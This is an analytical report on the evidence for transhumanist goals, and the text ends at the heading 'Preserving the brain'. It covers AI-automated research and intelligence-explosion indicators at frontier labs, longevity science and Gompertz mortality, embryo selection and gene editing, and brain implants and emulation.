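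In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure research work more broadly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a prototype index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, with these upper levels:

- **AL3:** AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
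- **AL4:** AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI finds the problem, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it with nobody involved.

By August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the February figure as less than 1 per cent, and Chan and colleagues put it at 1 per cent in March. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

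Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, which it used its own models to rate. A model might rate work by similar models too generously, or mistake a confident progress report for a finished task. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. A steady bias would inflate the February and August figures alike, so the rise from almost nothing to a quarter is better evidence than the 26 per cent figure itself.

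Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the index the clearest sign yet that AI can speed up the development of future models, though the index measures Claude's share of the work rather than how much faster the work gets done. If Claude only took over tasks that staff would have finished just as quickly, it could lead 26 per cent of the work without speeding up anything. If all of its work were added to what staff already did, the total would be about 35 per cent larger, but some of that extra work might be experiments that nobody had thought worth running before.

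The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. People still direct the work and set the priorities.

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusually deep access to the company. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine the redacted evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

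### Does AI make researchers faster?

In a 2025 randomised trial, Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and allowed them to use AI tools on a random subset of 246 tasks. The developers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they still believed it had made them faster.

The result is out of date as a measurement of AI. The developers used tools from early 2025, when the longest time horizon was about an hour. They also worked on large programs they already knew well. The gap between what they believed and what happened is still relevant because most later evidence consists of people's own estimates. In a METR survey in early 2026, technical workers estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. That April, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive.

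METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Staff may remember the task AI finished in ten minutes and forget the afternoon they spent correcting its mistakes. They may also count work they would never have done without AI. The rising estimates probably reflect a real improvement, but their size is not reliable.

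Anthropic's assessment of its overall speedup from AI is lower than its staff's estimates. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI makes its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

AI can increase the amount of code eightfold while speeding up research much less. A research project might take ten days: four to write the code, two for a colleague to review it, and four to run the experiment. If AI makes the writing eight times faster, the project still takes six and a half days, so it goes only about 1.5 times as fast. If the colleague also has twice as much code to read, the review takes four days and the project goes less than 1.2 times as fast. Something like this has happened at Anthropic, where human review has become the constraint,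 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### How far the gains are from the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues provide the most useful comparison between these measurements and the feedback models. They compare a threshold of 15 per cent more research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index with an estimated gain of 9 per cent.

The threshold comes from two observations. First, research effort and algorithmic efficiency, the amount that developers can achieve with a given amount of training computation, have each roughly tripled every year. Each doubling of effort has therefore produced one doubling of efficiency, which makes r equal to 1. Second, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort in turn, which requires an increase of a little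 over 15 per cent per point.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the time of the first model and the reported fourfold benefit by the time of the second. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to meet the threshold throughout.

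They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If Anthropic's research is less than twice as fast, the same calculation gives less than 4.5 per cent per point. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, even a fourfold gain in labour multiplies total effort by only about 1.6, or 3 per cent per point.

The threshold is also uncertain, because estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows differ widely. The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' formula to estimates they cite, with research effort still tripling each year.

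| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18 per cent |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15 per cent |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13 per cent |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7 per cent |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent per point would exceed the threshold, but a gain of 4.5 per cent would not. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower r and raise the threshold again.

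An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity only doubled, but the whole increase came in the last five points, the current gain would be about 15 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is rising, and Chan and colleagues expect newer systems to be approaching the threshold. The evidence suggests that AI progress did not yet sustain its own acceleration over this period, but it does not rule out that the newest models have brought it close.

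A better experiment would randomly assign Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, to similar research teams within a company and test whether the teams with the newer model achieve 15 per cent more. It would need many teams to detect such a difference, and it would have to measure useful results instead of lines of code. As a cheaper source of evidence, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If extra staff would add little without extra computing power, a lack of computing power would soon limit automated researchers too.

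### Signs that an explosion had begun

Fast progress alone does not show that an explosion has begun, because companies can also speed up by buying more computers and hiring more people. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the two cases with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Like r, it compares the feedback with the rising difficulty of further progress, and improvements compound only if the number is above 1. It can pass 1 before progress visibly speeds up, just as an epidemic can be growing while there are still few cases.

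A burst of progress may also end quickly. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them almost free, training costs about half as much, and further improvements to that process can save little more. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI is better at some parts of the work than others. It should help most where a computer can easily check the result, as when engineers tune software to run faster on a chip. Those gains are also limited, because code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed on that chip.

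Several readings together would be much stronger evidence that an explosion had started:

- Algorithmic efficiency grows well above its usual yearly rate while staff and computing power grow no faster than before.
- Each new model raises research productivity by more than the last, and by more than the threshold, in experiments instead of surveys.
- AI systems produce most of the research advances that companies actually adopt, and some of the work reaches AL5.
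- The time from one substantial improvement to the next keeps shrinking, including for improvements that need a new training run.
- The gains continue for several generations and extend to work that a computer cannot easily score.

Of these, only the AI share of the work has clearly moved, and at Anthropic it has moved very fast, but it is also the least informative measure of speed. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that existing benchmarks and other evidence are not enough to determine where automated research is heading, and that an extreme explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Much of the missing evidence is accounting data. To work out how strong the feedback loop is, researchers need to know how companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues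 found almost no public data on spending on running AI researchers, the part of the budget that would grow fastest if the loop took hold.

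## Biological evidence on longer lives and genetic enhancement

Transhumanists hope that biology will let people live much longer and have more intelligent children. Actuaries have studied human death rates for centuries, and genetic studies now cover millions of people. These data show how large a change each goal requires and how much progress researchers have made.

### Gompertz's law

In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz showed that adult death rates rise exponentially with age. His formula is:

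m(x) = a × e^(bx)

Here m(x) is the yearly death rate at age x, a sets the overall level, and b sets how fast the rate rises. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits the formula to American men in 2010–2019 with a = 0.000058 and b = 0.085. With these values, a man's risk of dying within a year is about 0.4 per cent at 50, 1 per cent at 60, 2 per cent at 70 and 5 per cent at 80. The rate doubles every 8.2 years, close to the roughly 8 years that *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* gives for people in general. Kirkwood (2015) explains in *Deciphering death* that biologists no longer regard the formula as a fundamental law, partly because other patterns appear in advanced old age. It is still accurate enough for rough calculations about the ages at which most people die.

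Suppose a treatment halves the death rate at every adult age. Because death rates double with every 8 years of age, a 68-year-old would then have the risk that a 60-year-old had before. The same shift applies at every adult age, so the treatment would add roughly 8 years to life expectancy.

This is why curing even a major disease adds so little to life expectancy. If cancer caused a quarter of deaths at every age, curing it would cut death rates by a quarter and, by the formula, add 3.3 years. In *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, Olshansky reports similar estimates: curing cancer would add about 3 years, curing heart disease would add 4.5, and curing all fatal diseases would raise life expectancy at birth to about 90.

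Stopping a person's risk of death from rising is much harder. Under Gompertz's law, the risk grows by about 9 per cent each year. To cancel this, death rates at each age must fall by about 8 per cent every year for as long as the person lives. A man whose risk stayed at its level at 60 would live about another hundred years on average, compared with about another twenty if it stayed at its level at 80.

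### Testing longevity escape velocity

The biologist Aubrey de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, named this threshold "actuarial escape velocity" and put it at a fall in death rates of about 10 per cent a year. It is now better known as longevity escape velocity, the rate of medical progress that adds a year of remaining life expectancy for each year a person lives. The table shows what different rates of progress would achieve if death rates double with every 8 years of age.

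| Yearly fall in death rates at each age | Life expectancy gained each year | What happens to a person's own risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 42 days | Doubles every 9 years |
| 2 per cent | 85 days | Doubles every 10 years |
| 4 per cent | 172 days | Doubles every 15 years |
| 8.3 per cent | 365 days | Stays constant |
| 10 per cent | 444 days | Halves every 37 years |

Actual progress is near the top of the table. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) studied 450 regions of Western Europe in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*. From 1992 to the mid-2000s, life expectancy rose by about 100 days a year for men and 72 for women. By 2018–2019 the gains had fallen to 55 and 35 days. Under Gompertz's law, these gains imply that death rates were falling by about 2 per cent a year at first and about 1 per cent later. Just before the COVID-19 pandemic, life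 expectancy in Western Europe was therefore rising at 10 to 15 per cent of escape velocity. Even the world record for women's life expectancy, which rose by three months a year for 160 years, rose at only a quarter of escape velocity.

De Grey does not expect ordinary medicine to close this gap. He proposes repairing seven kinds of molecular and cellular damage that build up with age. If the first treatments extended healthy life by 30 per cent, patients would gain about 20 years, during which researchers could develop better treatments. Each round of treatment would only have to keep patients alive until the next, so nobody would have to wait for a complete cure.

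The reasoning is sound, but by the formula, the first treatments would have to cut every adult death rate by more than 80 per cent to add 20 years of life. Later treatments would also have to deal with forms of decline that nobody has yet lived long enough to develop. De Grey thought effective human treatments were probably at least 25 years away, and possibly 100.

He also named a laboratory result that would show the approach was working. Scientists would take mice from a long-lived strain when they were two-thirds of the way through their normal lifespan and triple the mice's remaining time. If such mice usually live three years, treatment at age two would have to keep them alive until five.

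### Is radical life extension implausible?

In 2024 S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, and three colleagues concluded that radical life extension is implausible this century. They defined it as a gain of about 0.3 years in life expectancy each year, less than a third of longevity escape velocity. They studied the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, along with Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019.

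UIC Today's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* describes a study which found that life expectancy in the longest-living populations rose by an average of only six and a half years after 1990, or about 0.22 years annually. According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, the study estimated that recently born girls had an average 5.1 per cent chance of reaching 100, and boys 1.8 per cent. Even in Hong Kong, the figures were only 12.8 and 4.4 per cent.

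According to the same article, death rates would have to fall by 9.5 per cent for men and 20.3 per cent for women to add one year to life expectancy. The men's figure is close to the 8.3 per cent that Gompertz's law gives. The women's figure needs caution because it is more than twice as high, and under the law a cut of that size would add about 2.6 years, not one. The article does not explain the difference.

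Most critics accept the data but object to the title. De Grey complained that the study gives no reason to call breakthroughs against ageing implausible. The biologist Steven Austad, who bet Olshansky in 2000 that someone already alive would reach 150, said the study didn't affect their bet because they had always agreed that Austad could win only with such a breakthrough. Olshansky calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and wants more research on slowing ageing. The study is therefore strong evidence about medicine that treats one disease at a time but weak evidence about treatments that change ageing itself.

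The slowdown may not reflect a biological limit. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, studied people by year of birth in 23 rich countries. They forecast that life expectancy in the leading countries will rise 37 to 52 per cent more slowly for people born between 1939 and 2000 than for those born between 1900 and 1938, and that none of the later birth years will reach a life expectancy of 100. In Switzerland, more than half of the slowdown came from smaller falls in deaths before age five, because few such deaths were left to prevent. Ages 60 and over accounted for only 5 per cent.

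Preventable disease also affects how fast life expectancy rises. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* links slower gains after 2011 to weaker progress against heart disease and cancer, and to persistent risks such as poor diet and obesity. Bonnet and colleagues found that gains held up much better in the longest-living tenth of regions than elsewhere. Life expectancy in those regions rose by 77 days a year for men and 44 for women in the 2010s. Other regions could therefore still gain years by catching up.

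None of this suggests that ageing has slowed. In *The Compensation Effect of Mortality*, Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2025) found that death rates in industrialised countries still converge at ages 95 to 100, as they did more than three decades ago, despite large falls at younger ages. Medicine has helped many more people reach old age but has had much less effect on what happens to them after that.

### Ageing treatments in mice and in people

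Biologists can extend the lives of laboratory animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* notes that silencing a single gene nearly doubled the lifespan of a worm. The drug with the best evidence for extending life in mice is rapamycin, which doctors give to transplant patients to prevent organ rejection. In 2009 David Harrison and colleagues reported that starting mice on rapamycin at 600 days old, late in life for a mouse, raised the age at which 90 per cent had died by 9 per cent in males and 14 per cent in females.

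Senolytics are drugs that kill senescent cells, which have stopped dividing and release substances that inflame the tissue around them. In a 2018 study by Ming Xu and colleagues, old mice given two such drugs lived 36 per cent longer after treatment began than untreated mice. Because the mice were already near the end of their lives, their total lifespan increased by a much smaller percentage. Neither result comes close to meeting de Grey's test.

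Percentage gains in mouse lifespan may not carry over to people. Living 10 per cent longer would mean about 8 more years for a person but a few more months for a mouse. De Grey expects drugs that imitate a restricted diet to give people closer to a few months than 8 years, because long-lived species probably gain proportionately less from scarce food.

The benefit of a treatment also depends on whether it delays ageing or slows it. Phillips, Sedore and colleagues (2024), in *LIFE EXTENSION VIA GENETIC/DRUG INTERVENTIONS OCCURS BY DELAYING THE ONSET OF AGING*, conclude that the interventions they analysed delay ageing without slowing it. A delay adds a fixed number of years. A treatment that slowed ageing from age 40, so that the risk of death doubled every 10 years instead of every 8, would halve the risk at 80 and cut it by more at later ages.

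Results in humans are modest so far. In the PEARL trial, published in 2025, healthy older adults took weekly rapamycin or a placebo for 48 weeks. The drug did not significantly reduce deep abdominal fat, the trial's main measure, though women on the higher dose gained lean tissue. In a 2024 trial by Joshua Farr and colleagues in 60 postmenopausal women, senolytics did not significantly reduce the main measure of bone loss after 20 weeks. Neither trial was large or long enough to detect an effect on survival.

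Researchers could detect a large effect without following people for a whole lifetime. If untreated people had a 2 per cent yearly risk of death, a trial with about 1,500 participants would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halved death rate within three years. A trial of a drug that added only one year of life would need about 70,000 participants.

Partial cellular reprogramming is more ambitious, because it tries to make old cells work like young ones. Scientists can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell by switching on four genes. Partial reprogramming uses fewer genes or a shorter exposure, so that the cell regains youthful patterns of gene activity but keeps its identity. In 2024 scientists at the biotechnology company Rejuvenate Bio reported that such a treatment roughly doubled the remaining lifespan of very old mice. But those mice would otherwise have lived only about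 nine more weeks, so the gain was about ten weeks, or about 7 per cent of their total lifespan.

The first human trial tests a treatment for damaged optic nerves. Life Biosciences (2026) announced in January that the American drug regulator had cleared the company's gene therapy, ER-100, for testing. Doctors inject a virus carrying three of the four genes into the eye, and patients take an antibiotic for eight weeks to switch the genes on. Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial* reports that about 18 participants are planned and that the eye is fairly self-contained, which would limit the harm if something went wrong.

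In October 2026 Life Biosciences reported on the first three patients in its trial, all with glaucoma. None had a serious adverse event in 56 days, and two improved on a visual-field test. The safety board recommended a dose three times as large. These results justify continuing the trial, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the treatment works, because the trial has no untreated comparison group, visual-field scores vary from day to day, and patients often improve with practice. The News International's *FDA clears first age-reversal gene therapy trial for vision loss* gives May 2027 as the expected completion date for the main measurements.

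Even if reprogramming cells works in the eye, the rest of the body would still need treatment. Too much reprogramming can make cells lose their identity or become cancerous, and different tissues may need different doses. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, whose authors include a cancer cell biologist, expresses doubt that anyone can get the dose right throughout the body.

### Choosing among embryos

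Clinics that offer in vitro fertilisation can already test embryos for single-gene diseases. For a trait such as intelligence, which thousands of genetic variants influence slightly, they can add up the variants' estimated effects to give each embryo a predicted score. The expected gain from choosing the highest score is:

Expected gain = E(n) × s

E(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, on average. The standard deviation of predicted scores among siblings is s. For ten embryos, E(n) is 1.54. If s is 3 IQ points, the expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is 1.54 × 3, or about 4.6 points.

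The spread, s, depends on how well the genetic predictor works. If the predictor explains a share v of the differences in IQ through the direct effects of genes, s is about 15 × √(v/2), because siblings differ genetically about half as much as unrelated people. A spread of 3 points needs a predictor that explains 8 per cent of the differences. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that the common variants in current tests could explain at least 33 per cent, which gives a spread of about 6 points. *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) used a spread of 7.5 points, which requires 50 per cent.

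| Usable embryos | Spread of 3 points | Spread of 6 points | Spread of 7.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 18.8 |

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that selecting among ten embryos could raise IQ by 11.5 points, assuming an excellent genetic predictor. They still expected embryo selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years.

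Measured predictive power is well below what they assumed. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues used data from three million people to build a score that explained 12 to 16 per cent of the differences in years of schooling. But only a little over half of each variant's apparent effect came directly from a person's own genes. Much of the rest reflects family background, which does not help parents choose between sibling embryos. The explained share depends on the square of the effect, so counting only direct effects reduces 14 per cent, the middle of the range, to about 4. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would then gain about 3.4 points on a scale like that of IQ. The reduction seems to be smaller for scores that predict test results instead of schooling.

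Companies have made larger claims. In 2024 the *Guardian* reported that Heliospect Genomics was telling prospective customers that choosing from ten embryos would add more than six IQ points. By the formula, a gain that large would require its predictor to explain about 14 per cent of IQ differences through direct effects alone. In 2025, when Herasight and Nucleus Genomics were selling IQ predictions for embryos, the geneticist Shai Carmi told the *Wall Street Journal* that selection with current predictors would add three or four points on average. The companies' claims are possible, but buyers need to see independent tests on siblings.

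The expected gain is also only an average. With a spread of 3 points, the chosen child would outscore a randomly chosen sibling only a little over 60 per cent of the time, because the prediction misses most of what makes siblings differ. Many couples also have fewer than ten usable embryos, and the best one may not lead to a birth.

Shulman and Bostrom thought that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could lead to much larger changes. Couples could then have hundreds of embryos, although the table shows that, with a spread of 3 points, going from 10 embryos to 100 adds less than 3 points. Breeding several generations of cells in the laboratory and selecting from each one would add more. Scientists have bred mice from eggs made from stem cells, but the human version remains experimental.

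### Editing genes that children inherit

Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the change passes to later generations. By the end of 2025, the only publicly confirmed births from heritable editing were three children in China. He Jiankui had edited them as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. He announced the first two births in 2018. His data suggested that the edits differed from the natural mutation he wanted to copy and that some cells had different edits from others.

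Gene-editing tools can still cut an embryo's DNA in the wrong place, and the embryo may start dividing before the edit is complete. In 2020 Michael Zuccaro and colleagues found that cutting a chromosome in human embryos often made the cells lose part or all of it. Newer tools change single DNA letters without cutting both strands, which should reduce this risk. But doctors cannot check every cell of an embryo without destroying it.

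Enhancing intelligence would be much harder than correcting one faulty gene. In Okbay's study, a typical variant was associated with about 1.4 more weeks of schooling, so one extra year would take about 37 successful changes. Scientists often do not know which of several neighbouring variants causes an effect, and changing one may also raise the risk of a disease. In 2025 Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated that editing about ten well-chosen variants could greatly reduce a person's risk of some common diseases. They assumed that researchers would know the right variants and could edit them safely, which nobody can yet do.

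### What is likely by the mid-2040s

If life expectancy in Western Europe keeps rising at its recent pace, it will increase by two to three years over the next 20 years. If every region matched the recent pace of the leading ones, the increase would be up to about four years. Longevity escape velocity, where life expectancy rises by a year every year, would require an increase of 20 years over the same period. Reaching it in that time looks very unlikely unless AI greatly shortens both the search for treatments and the trials.

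Many interventions work in animals, so a drug that delays several diseases of ageing by a year or two is plausible, but the human trials so far do not make it probable. Partial reprogramming might become a treatment for some eye diseases, although only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. There is no comparable evidence for rejuvenating a whole person.

Embryo selection is already sold commercially, and better predictors could raise the average gain from choosing among ten embryos from three or four IQ points to nearly nine. Its effect on society would still be small. If one birth in a hundred gained 5 points, the national average would rise by 0.05 points, and most of the children would still be in school in the mid-2040s. By then, heritable editing might have prevented single-gene diseases in a few families, if regulators allowed it. Using it to raise intelligence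 would require safer tools and much better knowledge of which genetic variants affect intelligence.

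## Neuroscience evidence on brain implants, emulation and preservation

Choosing or editing embryos doesn't help people who are already alive. For them, transhumanists hope to connect the brain to a computer, copy it into one, or preserve it after death until it can be copied. Implants already help a small number of paralysed people, but nobody has yet emulated even a worm's brain or read a memory from a preserved brain.

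### How implants turn brain activity into movement and speech

Neurons signal each other with brief electrical pulses, which an electrode very close to the neuron can pick up. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the N1 implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, which has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. A robot inserts the threads, and the implant transmits its recordings wirelessly. The older Utah array, a stiff grid of 96 electrodes, has kept working in some people for years, but it usually picks up well under 150 separate neurons.

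A program called a decoder has to be trained on each person's recordings. For cursor control, the participant tries to move a paralysed hand towards targets on a screen. Some neurons fire faster when the person tries to move left, and others when they try to move right. The decoder fits a relationship between firing rates and direction, then uses it to estimate the intended direction from new activity and move the cursor.

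Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a decoder that matches attempted finger movements to the keys of an ordinary keyboard. A participant with a spinal cord injury typed 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6 per cent of the words.

To decode speech, the electrodes record from brain areas that control the mouth and throat while the participant tries to talk. The decoder estimates which speech sounds the participant is attempting, and a language model finds the most likely sentence. Context helps a great deal because when a sound is ambiguous, often only one of the possible words fits the sentence.

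### The best results so far

Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which collects the company's announcements, lists 21 participants worldwide in January 2026, up from 12 the previous September, according to a Reuters report that Human Progress quotes. An able-bodied person using a mouse conveys about 8 to 10 bits of information per second on average, a measure of both speed and accuracy. Several Neuralink participants reached this range, and one exceeded 10. Participants typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements linked to letters. These are the company's own figures, and no regulator has approved the device.

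In October 2026 Neuralink announced that a participant with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, had produced 75 words a minute in the first week of using a speech implant. The decoder had a vocabulary of 125,000 words and a word error rate of 5.8 per cent. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that the company plans to enrol about six people in the trial and has not published a peer-reviewed paper or said what task the participant performed. The task matters because reading set sentences aloud is easier to decode than free conversation.

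The speed is not new. 江流川 (2026) notes in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* that a team at the University of California, San Francisco reached 78 words a minute in 2023, and a Stanford team reached 62. But the Stanford decoder got 23.8 per cent of words wrong. If errors are independent, it would get every word of a ten-word sentence right about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent at Neuralink's error rate.

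The best evidence that a speech implant can be useful in daily life comes from a team at the University of California, Davis. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, describes a man with ALS who used one independently for two years and worked full time. 江流川 reports more than 3,800 hours of use over 19 months. Depending on which period is right, he used it for five to seven hours a day. At 99 per cent accuracy, about 90 per cent of ten-word sentences would have no errors. These results come from one patient, and other people's electrodes may record less well or lose their signal sooner.

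### Restored function and enhancement

El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports Elon Musk's claim that the output of Neuralink's first product will far exceed the fastest human speech or typing within a few years. The best speech implants currently reach about half the speed of ordinary conversation, and people converse at roughly 150 words a minute.

These trials enrolled people who had lost movement or speech, so they do not show whether an implant could enhance a healthy person's abilities. The participant who passed 10 bits per second came closest to enhancement, but that rate is only slightly above an average mouse user's, and a practised user might do better. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues improved epilepsy patients' scores on memory tasks by about a third. They stimulated the hippocampus, a region that forms new memories, with patterns recorded when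 the patients had remembered correctly. Epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may have restored lost ability rather than enhanced it.

Faster electrodes may not be enough for enhancement. Paradromics, another implant company, discusses Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister's estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second. If thought sets this limit, an implant could bypass slow fingers, but its user could still communicate only as fast as they decide what to say. The estimate comes from people who had to use their muscles, though, so it doesn't prove that the limit lies in the brain. An implant user who could sustain 20 or 30 bits per second would be good evidence against a 10-bit-per-second limit on thought.

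### What an emulation requires

An implant samples a tiny part of the brain. A single high-density probe has recorded about 100 of the brain's 86 billion neurons at once in humans. An emulation would have to include nearly all of them and produce the brain's behaviour through the same internal causes. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which might write like the author but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event the diary omits.

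In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap that treated emulation as an engineering problem. They concluded that if models of neurons' electrical activity are detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. At the time, the only animal with a complete wiring diagram, or connectome, was a worm. The work has five steps:

1. Preserve the brain so that its fine structure does not decay.
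2. Image it in enough detail to show synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal.
3. Trace each neuron through the images to find out which others it connects to.
4. Infer how each cell and synapse behaves.
5. Run the model and check it against the activity and behaviour of real animals.

The table shows how far scientists have got, and draws mostly on the account by Zanichelli and colleagues. It includes recordings from living brains because step 4 depends on them.

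| | Worm | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 300 | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Preserved and imaged at synapse level | Whole animal | Whole brain and nerve cord | 0.2 per cent of the brain | 0.00007 per cent of the brain |
| Wiring traced | Complete, in several animals | Complete | One cubic millimetre by computer, partly checked | One cubic millimetre by computer, 104 cells checked |
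| Neurons recorded at once | About half | Those in the top third of the brain | About 1 million | About 100 with one probe |
| Best model | 136 neurons, crawls towards a chemical | Whole brain, predicts feeding and grooming responses | Pieces of cortex | Full size, without real wiring |

The larval zebrafish, with about 100,000 neurons, may soon provide the most useful test. Researchers have recorded about 70,000 neurons in one fish while it responded to moving patterns, and are now mapping that fish's wiring. Scientists rarely have both kinds of data from one animal, so they usually fit one individual's activity to another's wiring.

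### From a fly to a human

The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a fly's 140,000 neurons would cost $14 million, and mapping a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion.

To map a human brain for $1 billion, scientists would have to cut the cost to about 1.2 cents per neuron, a further 8,600-fold reduction. The earlier 165-fold reduction took about 40 years. At the same average rate, the further reduction would take about 70 more years.

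Even the trillion-dollar figure is probably too low, because human neurons are much larger than a fish larva's and have more connections. Imaging costs depend mainly on volume, and a human brain has about 30 million times the volume of a fly's but only 600,000 times as many neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel. Before compression, the images would take up more than two zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives.

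Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, taking one to two minutes for each second of brain activity. But they had to guess the connections from brain scans that average over many thousands of cells. Their result shows that a computer can run a network of this size, but it provides very little evidence about whether anyone can make the network behave like a particular person.

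### Why a wiring diagram does not fix behaviour

Scientists published a wiring diagram of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986 but still cannot emulate the worm. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, doctoral student Davy Deng concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information.

An electron microscope shows where two neurons meet and how large the contact is. It shows little about which receptors are there or how easily the receiving cell fires, so contacts that look alike may have quite different effects. Neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they do not touch. Randi and colleagues activated individual neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often spread in ways that the wiring did not predict.

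A lack of effort may also explain part of the failure. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and the tools for activating and recording many of a worm's neurons are recent.

Two models of the fly are the best reply to Deng. Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system. They took the connections from microscope images, then set the connection strengths and response speeds by training the network to detect motion in films. The model neurons developed many of the responses that biologists had measured in real flies, including sensitivity to particular directions of movement. The wiring and the task together therefore supplied much of the information that the images lacked.

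Shiu and colleagues modelled more than 127,000 neurons across the fly's brain. They used each neuron's predicted neurotransmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. The only number they adjusted was the overall strength of all synapses, which they set so that activating sugar-sensing neurons made a feeding neuron fire at a realistic rate. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91 per cent were correct, including which neurons would trigger feeding or grooming.

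These results are strong evidence that wiring predicts how a signal travels from the senses to the muscles over a short time, but much weaker evidence about a whole mind. Lappalainen and colleagues could train their network because they knew what the circuit was for. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at the McGovern Institute, points out that nobody knows this for most of the brain. The model from Shiu and colleagues leaves out slow chemical signals, and its neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them. Neither model learns from experience while it runs. A human emulation with that limitation might be unable to remember a question it had just answered.

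An emulation of a human brain would also be harder to validate than a model of a fly's. Scientists can silence a neuron in a fly and see whether the fly behaves as the model predicts. They have no prospect of recording every neuron in a human brain, so they would have to use small animals to learn the rules that link brain structure to activity, test those rules in mice, and assume they hold in humans. If the rules were slightly wrong, the emulation might still talk sensibly but remember or feel things differently from the original person.

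### Preserving the brain

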